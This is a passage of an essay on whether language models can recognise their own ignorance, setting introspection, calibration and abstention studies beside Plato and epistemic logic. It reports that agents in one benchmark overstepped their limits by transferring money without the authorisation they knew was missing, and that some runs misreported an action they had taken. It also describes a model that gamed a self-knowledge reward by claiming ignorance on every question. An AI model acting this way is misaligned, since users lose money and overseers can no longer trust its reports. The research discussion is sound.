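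Felix Binder and colleagues applied the test with a second model in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour more accurately than another model trained on the first one's behaviour. The advantage appeared mostly in simple settings and did not carry over consistently to other tasks.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the model may have predicted its behaviour by simulating it, a possibility that Binder and colleagues acknowledged. For a factual question, simulation would mean trying to recall the answer and seeing what comes up. This would help with the minor poet, because no single year would stand out, but not with a model that is convinced Sydney is the capital of Australia, since "Sydney" would come up at once.

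In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested models' knowledge of language. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences provide a measure of its grammatical knowledge that does not depend on what it says about grammar. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues compared these probabilities with models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical. If a model had access to its own knowledge, its judgements should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities, but they did not. The two results need not conflict, because Binder and colleagues trained their models specifically for self-prediction.

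Later work is also divided. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved a great deal, but each did equally well when trained to judge claims about the other. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When they were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the measured rates, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 using the same records. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

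*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Written reasoning might explain this advantage in some models, but Google's Gemma 3 models also showed it, and they do not reason in writing. This is evidence that the explanations contain something specific to each model, but it may not show introspective access. The same parameters produce both the explanation and the behaviour, so both may reflect the model's habits without the explanation being a report on the behaviour.

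### Concepts inserted into a model's hidden state

Another way to test for access is to change a model's internal state and see whether the model reports the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published such experiments in 2025. He used steering to add a known concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the model's hidden states while it processed an unrelated question. The text contained no sign of the change. In a later study of the same kind, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the experimenters told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

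*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that models sometimes noticed an inserted concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. The paper concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Singh and colleagues question whether the models were detecting the alteration itself or only that something was odd. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials in which the researcher has altered it, so either kind of detection would produce the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They did not alter the hidden states on these trials.

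The researchers could not run the test on Anthropic's models, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. Both rarely reported an inserted thought on normal trials and detected a fair share of the real insertions. But both reported inserted thoughts even when only the prompt had changed. When the answer options were a change to the prompt, a change to the hidden states and no change, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of change apart.

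Singh and colleagues argue that the original test cannot show that models introspect, though they don't conclude that models lack introspection. For them, access to internal information is not enough, and the model must also represent its own state as a state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grew too large. Its report would be correct and would depend on the state, but few people would call that introspection. Their standard is stricter than recognised ignorance requires, since a person can treat himself as lacking an answer without a theory of how his memory works.

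A model that correctly names a concept added to its hidden states may not have recognized it, because the addition also makes the model more likely to write about that concept. Singh and colleagues cite work arguing that models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify the added concept. Detecting that something is unusual might still help a model abstain when asked about unfamiliar names.

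Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test closer to factual knowledge. Its designers gave models false evidence against a fact they knew, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France, and used the model's internal state to measure how strongly it favored each answer. They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from a set of examples. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on only the input representations of two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes were right 48% to 57% of the time. They had more training examples than the models, but their accuracy shows that the names alone contain enough information to predict the level this well. The models may therefore have relied on cues such as how common a name is.

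### Whether a model predicts its own correctness best

The experiments so far concern behaviour, grammar and inserted concepts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison to whether a model answers correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of other models given the same question.

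On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage in predicting its success. They helped with factual questions in only one model, Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success. This matches the second row of the invented table, where one model is simply the better predictor.

On about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong, so a sign of one model's success also predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding an advantage models have in predicting their own success, so they looked only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did in all three factual sets. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and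 grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, presumably because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem rather than the model.

The factual advantage is small, about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version of the comparison that also included Qwen-3-32B, the published figures imply that the three original models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.59 on these questions, even at the best layer. Selecting questions that exactly one of the two models gets right also works against the outside probes, because any sign that the second model will succeed pushes them toward the wrong prediction. So models have some private information about whether they know a fact, but most of what predicts their success is available to others. The experiment tested only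 the hidden states, not what the models say.

Questions that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others, which also complicates tests that avoid self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a game in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. If the model uses an internal sign of its confidence, it should delegate more of the questions that are hard for it. This is a good test of deference, one of the behavioural signs of recognised ignorance. But a model could also play the game well by judging how hard a question is in general.

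Yax and colleagues studied what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to estimate, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on new topics.

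The trained estimates did not always follow accuracy, however. Often they followed consistency, which Yax and colleagues define as

consistency = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if the model finds all options equally likely and 1 if it puts all its probability on one. Suppose that a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and each of three other cities, including Canberra, 0.01. Its accuracy on the question is then 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. An estimate based on consistency will be high, although the answer is wrong.

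For one Qwen model tested on new medical topics, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99). In general, the further a question was from the training set, the more closely the estimates followed consistency.

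Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because the model appears to detect how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare the other kind to the knowledge of an outside observer who has learned from a model's track record which subjects it is good at. The distinction is useful, but they did not test whether a second model could predict the first one's consistency equally well. An observer could measure that consistency by asking the same question many times. Song and colleagues have proposed a stricter standard, which compares a model's self-report only with outside methods that need no more computation than the report. Under this standard, an observer's success with repeated questioning would not count against first-person access. Detecting consistency in a single pass might meet the standard, provided that another model could not do the same from the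 question.

If consistency is what a model can detect in itself, it may struggle to recognize double ignorance. Training a model on its own record taught it to expect its confident errors only on questions similar to those in the record. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. That may be too strong, since probes in other experiments found signs of some of these errors, but those signs also weakened on new sets of questions.

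### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models directly on the match between their answers and their reports of whether they knew the answer. They asked a model each TriviaQA question in one conversation, and in a separate conversation asked only whether it knew the answer. A "yes" earned 2 points if the model's answer was right and none if it was wrong, while a "no" earned 1 point either way.

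The researchers made many copies of the model, added small random changes to each copy's parameters, and scored the results. They then shifted the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well, and repeated the process. They used this method instead of ordinary fine-tuning because the reward depends on two separate conversations.

Training has to include points for right answers because a model can otherwise make its reports accurate by declining to answer. When the researchers first rewarded only accurate reports, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every direct question and to report each time that it did not know. Its reports were then nearly perfect, but its accuracy on the questions was close to zero.

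To measure the gain, they used a score from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

Here h is the share of "yes" reports among questions the model answers correctly, and f is the share among those it answers wrongly. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that says "yes" equally often whether its answers are right or wrong scores 0. The shares in the table follow from the published rates.

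| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The three commercial models, all from 2025, claimed to know the answers to more than half of the questions they got wrong. Their reports of whether they knew an answer still matched whether they got it right in 82% to 91% of cases, because they answered so many questions correctly. A model can therefore have a high match rate even if it often fails to recognize what it doesn't know. After training, the two small Qwen models distinguished what they knew from what they didn't about as well as the best commercial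 model, though they knew far less.

Part of this gain comes from the model expressing information it already had. Before training, the probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to "yes" separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Training raised this to 0.75, a smaller improvement than the rise in d′ suggests.

Park and colleagues ran several checks to rule out shortcuts. The gain carried over to three question sets besides TriviaQA. It also appeared when the researchers dropped the separate question and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know, an instruction absent from the training. The 3-billion-parameter model answered when it knew the answer and abstained when it did not in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

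In the most interesting check, the researchers taught the smaller model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on TriviaQA only. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model could not have learned from older text which fictional questions were easy, but it may have recognised subjects or wordings from the half it had just studied. That would be information about its own training, though it would show that the model was familiar with a question more than that it knew the answer.

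These checks make it unlikely that the model learned only which kinds of trivia question are hard. They don't establish introspective access, because none of the main experiments trains a second model on the same record to see whether it predicts as well. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a second model might come close. For now, it is safest to say that the models learned to make better use of signs of their own success, some of which may be available only to the model itself.

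The experiment also shows that a model can learn when to write "I do not know" without learning to report what it knows when asked directly. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the base version of the smaller Qwen model. The result was excellent by R-Tuning's usual measure, which rose from 15% to 93%. But d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which means the model was now more likely to claim to know an answer when it was about to get it wrong than when it was about to get it right.

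### A learned picture of what AI can do

A model that draws on text about earlier AI systems will tend to underrate itself if it is more capable than they were. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind in a test of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 gave the right value for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% of the facts it said it did not know right, compared with about 27% by chance.

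GPT-5's reports were still informative. If it denied knowing every fact it did not claim to know, these figures imply that it did know nearly all the facts it claimed to know. But it also said "I do not know" to a great many questions it could answer. Telling models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to know what happened later. Their accuracy stayed the same, so the instruction changed only what they said about their knowledge. Some models also claimed to know facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended. A learned picture of what an AI should know would explain these results, but so would training that rewards caution.

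In *LLMs don't know who they are* (5 December 2026), Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They recognised their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size class or version. These findings are preliminary, and Variengien calls them "quick experimental results".

The models were also poor judges of their own ability. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models guessed too low, and Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, gave about the same estimate as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. They hardly revised their estimates even when they had access to the web and could run code and test themselves. Most of the revisions came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they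 were a model released after that date.

Variengien suggests that models learn about themselves more from text about earlier systems than from their own performance, even though they attempted millions of difficult tasks in training. The missing version number is weak evidence for this, since a developer may choose the number after collecting most of the training text. The capability estimates are better evidence, because the models could have corrected them by testing themselves. But a model can misjudge its general ability and still have a usable signal that it doesn't know a particular person's birth year, and Variengien's questions did not test for that.

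## Does the distinction hold for a system that cannot inspect itself?

Experiments on introspection suggest that language models have at best narrow and unreliable access to their own states. If recognising one's ignorance required a clear view of one's own mind, models could rarely do it, and perhaps people couldn't either. Plato raised a version of this difficulty in a dialogue where Socrates asks what use knowledge about knowledge would be.

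### The doctor and the quack

In Plato's *Charmides*, the speakers try to define *sophrosyne*, which Lamb's 1927 translation renders as "temperance". Jowett, in the introduction to his own translation, also lists moderation, modesty, discretion and wisdom, and finds that none of them captures the word's full meaning. Critias, one of the speakers, proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself and of the lack of it. A temperate person would then know what he knows and what he does not, which is close to the wisdom Socrates claims in the *Apology*. Socrates doubts that any knowledge can have itself as its object, but he grants the point and asks what such knowledge would achieve.

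People know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art. Socrates concludes that knowledge of knowledge, which is none of these, could let a person know that he knows something, but not what he knows.

He then supposes that the temperate man wants to find out whether someone is a real doctor. Medicine differs from other sciences by its subject, health and disease, so the temperate man has to ask whether what the other says about that subject is true and whether his treatments are right. Only someone who has learned medicine can judge that, so a temperate man who hasn't learned it cannot tell a doctor from someone who "does not know but pretends or thinks he does". That phrase covers both the unsupported assertion and double ignorance, and he cannot detect either if all he has is knowledge of knowledge.

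The argument is equally troubling when people examine themselves. Someone who has never studied medicine cannot tell which of his opinions about fevers amount to knowledge, because checking them requires the medical knowledge he lacks. Likewise, a model that takes Sydney for the capital of Australia would have to check this against what it has learned about geography, which includes the error.

Scholars' accounts of Socrates' method suggest two replies. Hugh Benson, in *Socratic Wisdom* (2000), holds that the elenchus establishes only that a speaker's beliefs conflict. An examiner who knows no medicine can still notice that a quack recommends bleeding for a fever on Monday and forbids it for the same fever on Tuesday. Inconsistency can therefore reveal ignorance to an outsider, but consistency cannot prove knowledge, since a quack who always gives the same bad advice will pass. Semantic entropy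 likewise misses wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Lesher's reading of the *Apology* suggests the other reply. If Socratic wisdom consists only in not thinking that one knows, it requires no test of expertise. A person with no idea how to treat a cataract can notice that nothing comes to mind. The argument in the *Charmides* is then a problem only when an opinion does come to mind, so it casts more doubt on whether a model can recognize the Sydney error than on whether it can recognize that it does not know the poet's birth year.

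Socrates also leaves out results as evidence. A layman can count how many of a doctor's patients recover, much as a developer can grade a model's answers and train a classifier on the grades. Socrates does allow that knowledge of knowledge may have a smaller use, in helping a person learn a subject more easily and then examine others on it more reliably.

### Why double ignorance is hidden from its holder

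A short proof shows that nobody can know that she is now doubly ignorant about a particular matter. Let Kp mean that a person knows p, and Bp that she believes p. Double ignorance about p is then

¬Kp ∧ BKp

which means that she does not know p but believes that she knows it. Suppose that she knew this about herself:

K(¬Kp ∧ BKp)

Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so she knows that she does not know p. Whoever knows something also believes it, so she believes that she does not know p (B¬Kp). But whatever she knows is true, so she also believes that she knows p (BKp). This contradicts the last assumption, that nobody believes a statement and its negation at the same time.

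Recognised ignorance produces no such conflict. A passenger who cannot steer believes that he cannot, and he may know it too.

The assumption of consistent beliefs is the most doubtful of the four, since the elenchus works because people do hold conflicting opinions. But those opinions are usually so loosely related that the speaker has never compared them. The proof concerns a direct contradiction about one question, and someone who was thinking both "I know this" and "I do not know this" would hardly count as convinced.

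The proof also allows another person to know that she is doubly ignorant, and allows her to find out later that she was. She may even know now that some of her convictions are mistaken without knowing which. A well-calibrated model that gives a hundred answers with 97% confidence is in a comparable position, since about three will be wrong. The proof applies to a single conversation at most, because a model's beliefs, if it has any, can change between conversations. It might deny knowing an answer in one and give that answer confidently in another.

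The philosopher Kit Fine proved a related result that does not mention belief at all. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, calls a person ignorant whether p if she knows neither p nor its negation:

Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

A person has second-order ignorance about p, written IIp, if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. Fine assumes S4, a standard logic of knowledge in which whatever a person knows is true and she knows that she knows it (positive introspection). If she knew whether p, she would know that she knew, and so she would not be ignorant about her own ignorance. Second-order ignorance therefore implies that she is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is. She cannot know this whole fact about herself, because she would then know that she was ignorant, which would make the second part false, and nobody can know a falsehood.

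In S4 this leaves three possibilities for any question: a person has the answer, knows that she lacks it, or is ignorant at every level, unable to know of her ignorance, of her ignorance of that ignorance, and so on. Someone who has never heard of Neptune is ignorant at every level, so a person can be unaware of her ignorance without thinking she knows the answer. Wrongly thinking she knows makes her ignorance harder to discover, because she will give her wrong answer when asked, whereas someone who has never heard of Neptune will see at once that she has no answer.

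Fine's result depends heavily on positive introspection. In the weaker logic T, which lacks that principle, a person can know of her second-order ignorance. In the stronger logic S5, whoever lacks knowledge always knows that she lacks it, which rules out the people Socrates refuted, who wrongly thought they knew. *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a reply to Fine, accepts his theorem but argues that people can justifiably assert their second-order ignorance even though they cannot know of it.

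Current models do not satisfy positive introspection. GPT-5, for example, could often give the right value for economic facts it said it did not know. Fine's theorem therefore does not apply to such models. The shorter proof about double ignorance does not use positive introspection, so it still applies as long as the model's beliefs are consistent.

Logicians have also defined the worse condition by false belief. Fan (2024), in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, examines "radical ignorance", a notion that earlier logicians proposed to capture the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. A person is radically ignorant about p if she knows neither p nor its negation and believes whichever of the two is false. If knowledge is true and implies belief, and beliefs do not conflict, the definition reduces to

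(Bp ∧ ¬p) ∨ (B¬p ∧ p)

Fan points out that the original proposal left out the assumption that beliefs do not conflict. The proof above depends on the same assumption.

Radical ignorance is not exactly the same as double ignorance. It includes someone who has a mistaken hunch but doesn't claim to know, and it excludes someone who has a true opinion and wrongly thinks it is knowledge.

Fan also shows that a person's errors can reveal her other beliefs. If she is wrong about q, then she believes p exactly when she is also wrong about "p and q". For example, if she wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, then she believes that Paris is France's capital exactly when she also wrongly believes "Paris is France's capital and Sydney is Australia's". Her false beliefs are therefore enough to determine everything she believes, but only if she has at least one.

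### How well people inspect themselves

People may have less direct access to their own minds than these logics suggest. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer might, using general ideas about why anyone would do such a thing. They did not deny that people have access to their sensations or to what they are attending to.

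The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), arguing that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting evidence, with the same faculty they use to understand others. This evidence includes inner speech and mental images as well as outward behaviour, so people still have more evidence about themselves than anyone else does. His theory is controversial, but if it is right, people who recognise that they do not know something have inferred it, perhaps from their own hesitation or from finding that nothing came to mind.

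Research on animals suggests that a creature can recognize that it is likely to be wrong without describing itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a task in which a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. The rat then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Waiting makes sense only if the choice was probably right, and such experiments suggest that animals use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to wait.

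### Three positions on an "I do not know" from outside

Suppose a model answers "Sydney", but a separate classifier predicts an error and replaces the answer with "I do not know" before the user sees it. Developers already build similar systems. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model works through a task step by step, and the system passes a step to a larger model whenever an uncertainty score computed from the small model's probabilities exceeds a threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an earlier system, FrugalGPT, which tries models in order of cost until a separate scorer accepts an answer.

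Someone who thinks Socrates' distinction requires awareness will say that nothing in this system has recognised its ignorance, since the model still treats Sydney as the capital and the classifier only computes a number. This fits the ordinary sense of "recognise", but it is hard to say how much awareness to require. If awareness means observing one's own beliefs directly, then on Carruthers's theory people don't have it either. If inferring one's ignorance from evidence is enough, the model might qualify once it received the classifier's warning and took it into account.

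Others may hold that the distinction needs only the right dispositions. On this view, a person recognises her ignorance if she tends to defer to those who know, to inquire, and to avoid acting on the wrong opinion. Whether a system does so depends on what its classifier controls. If the classifier only replaces a sentence, the model may still book a flight to Sydney for a user who wants to visit Australia's parliament. If its warning also starts a search, passes the question to someone better informed and stops the booking, the combined system has the dispositions, though the model inside it does not.

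A third position is that, for models, the distinction describes only outputs. Most benchmarks are scored this way in practice. The classifier's "I do not know" then counts as recognised ignorance regardless of what produced it, which suits a user who only wants to avoid false statements. But "1861" from a model that is internally uncertain and "Sydney" from one that is not both count simply as wrong answers, so unsupported assertion is no longer distinguished from double ignorance, even though the two may need different remedies.

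The dispositional view fits the *Apology* best, since Socrates' recognition of his ignorance consists largely in what he does about it. Researchers can also test a model for this disposition without settling whether the model is aware of anything. Because a developer could write rules for all three kinds of behaviour, researchers need to check whether the behaviour depends on how likely the model is to be right, including on questions for which nobody wrote a rule.

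### Whether confidence governs a model's choices

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then added abstention as a fifth option and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's general difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

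To test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain, the researchers steered the hidden states of another model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The pushes were at most about 6% of the size of the hidden state, so they are unlikely to have just overwhelmed the model. However, the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstention with questions on which it barely did. The direction may therefore contain a preference for the abstention option as well as confidence in the answer.

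The confidence that drives these choices is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Just before Gemma answered, its hidden state separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59.

Kumaran's later experiment found the same looseness in models' stated confidence. Models answered a question and rated their confidence before being told that they would decide whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and question set, the stated rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. For confidence computed from token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. In two Gemma models, the hidden state after the answer indicated whether the model would stand by it, even before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of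 readiness to commit. That is fairly close to what the *Laws* calls a conceit of wisdom, since a model can be ready to stand by a wrong answer.

Confidence influences which questions a model declines, but models often fail to decline more questions when the penalty for an error is larger. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, and only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence.

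Wang and colleagues then used an outside rule to determine whether each model should answer or abstain, based on its stated confidence and the known penalty. This raised the scores of all ten models on these questions, but every score stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining. The rule does not require the model to treat itself as ignorant, so the system avoids some errors without changing the model's own tendency to answer.

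### Deferring to those who know

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model should defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking, which is not always when the model is most uncertain. Alcibiades gives the tiller to the helmsman because the helmsman can steer. Giving it to a passenger as uncertain as he is would not help.

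In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a figure for how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a human. Every model passed fewer cases to a human as the figure rose, but the threshold at which it was equally likely to act or pass the case on varied widely. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models were so cautious that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Without the figure, most models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

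The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the stated accuracy, calculate the expected loss and choose accordingly. It made almost no mistakes, even in a domain it had not trained on. When they removed the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and the model made up figures for the calculation. The training had taught it to act on a known risk of error but not to recognise the risk itself.

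Models also make poor use of what they are told about an expert's accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open-weight models could either answer a question or use an expert's answer, sometimes for a score penalty. All seven asked for help more often when their confidence was lower, as someone who recognises her ignorance should. But when asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4 and +6 percentage points. A model that maximised its expected score would have raised its rate by 42 to 72 points.

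When the penalty for asking the expert was largest, a model scored lower with the expert's correct answer than with its own wrong answer. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a separate numerical task, all seven models nearly always read the stated penalty correctly and could tell which of two numbers was larger, though at least one often misread the stated chance that its own answer was right. They chose the better action 59% to 69% of the time when given only the accuracies and penalties.

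As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an outside rule did better than the models' own choices. You and colleagues used one to choose between eight models' answers and those of a stronger model, and it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. But a version that used only each model's overall accuracy, ignoring its confidence in the particular answer, did just as well. The gain came from handling costs properly and is not evidence that the system recognised which answers were wrong.

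### Inquiring when the answer is missing

A model with a search engine or calculator can inquire instead of guessing. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether four models do so when they need to. They first had each model attempt every question ten times without help, and counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once. They then gave the models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search engine for the factual questions, which came from a set called TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of questions on which each model used the tool, calculated from their published counts.

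| Model | Calculator used when needed | Calculator used when not needed | Search used when needed | Search used when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models used a tool more often when they needed it, but in every case except one they still failed to use it most of the times they needed it. In the eighth comparison, the smallest Llama model used the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone.

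Probes of a model's hidden states could often detect whether it needed a tool, more clearly for arithmetic than for factual questions. Another set predicted whether the model would call one. In the late layers, just before the model began its reply, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so a strong sign of need did little to make a call more likely. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to the step from recognising a need to acting on it. "Recognising" may be too strong, since a probe can detect how hard a question is even if the model does not use that information. Still, a model that guesses despite an internal sign that it needs a tool is making an unsupported assertion, and on the dispositional view it has not recognised its ignorance.

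Larger commercial models' decisions to search also depend on more than whether they know the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five of these models on questions they should have been able to answer and on news published after their training. It concludes that part of the apparent self-knowledge in their decisions is sensitivity to the wording of the question. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's decisions to search the web did not cleanly separate the cases where searching helped from those where it made no difference or did harm.

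A model can also inquire by asking the user. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out what a speaker was referring to and could request clarification. GPT-5-mini asked more often when it was uncertain, but the Qwen2.5-VL models' requests had little to do with their uncertainty. Many requests were uninformative, and answers from humans rarely improved the models' performance. Socrates questions people to find something out, and a question that could not change the outcome is weak evidence that a model is disposed to do the same.

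### Not acting on the wrong opinion

A model that carries out tasks can do harm that a later "I do not know" will not undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as banking and travel. The two tasks in each pair differed by a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. The model should carry out the task without the flaw, and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It scored only if it got both right, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

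The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful when an action would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance, than when they only had to write a report. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the rates may be out of date.

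The tasks test more than ignorance of facts, but several flaws leave the model without information it needs. The models did best when the flaw was a missing tool (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). A missing tool may be easier to notice because the model has no way to proceed, whereas conflicting evidence leaves it with at least one answer it can accept. This resembles the difference between having no idea how to treat a cataract and having a wrong idea.

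Some tasks had flaws that became visible only during the task. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model had already received the result that should have stopped it. It may have overlooked the result, but in some cases it had mentioned the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing but still transferred $500 without authorisation.

In 115 runs, about 2.6% of the total, a model took the action and then claimed to have refrained. These runs are a problem for the view that the distinction concerns outputs alone. A model judged only by its words would pass, even though the money is gone. Counting actions as outputs would avoid this result, but it would make the view much harder to separate from the dispositional one.

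Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, argue that tests which reward only finished tasks encourage agents to comply when they should stop. They propose a checkpoint that examines each action before the agent takes it. If the agent lacks a clear instruction, adequate evidence or the authority to act, the checkpoint blocks the action and has the agent ask the user, verify the facts or hand the task over. This resembles the separate classifier, but it controls what the system does as well as what it writes. The combined system could therefore have all three Socratic dispositions even if the model had none. But a checkpoint can detect missing evidence more easily than a confident false belief. To catch "Sydney", it would need knowledge of geography, just as the examiner in the *Charmides* needs knowledge of medicine to catch the quack.

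## How can a wrong conviction be turned into recognised ignorance?

An outside checkpoint can stop a model from acting on a false belief, but it leaves the model's confidence in that belief unchanged. Socrates wanted people to give up the conviction itself. In Plato's *Meno* he does this with a geometry problem, in steps simple enough to compare with what developers can do to a model.

### The boy and the square

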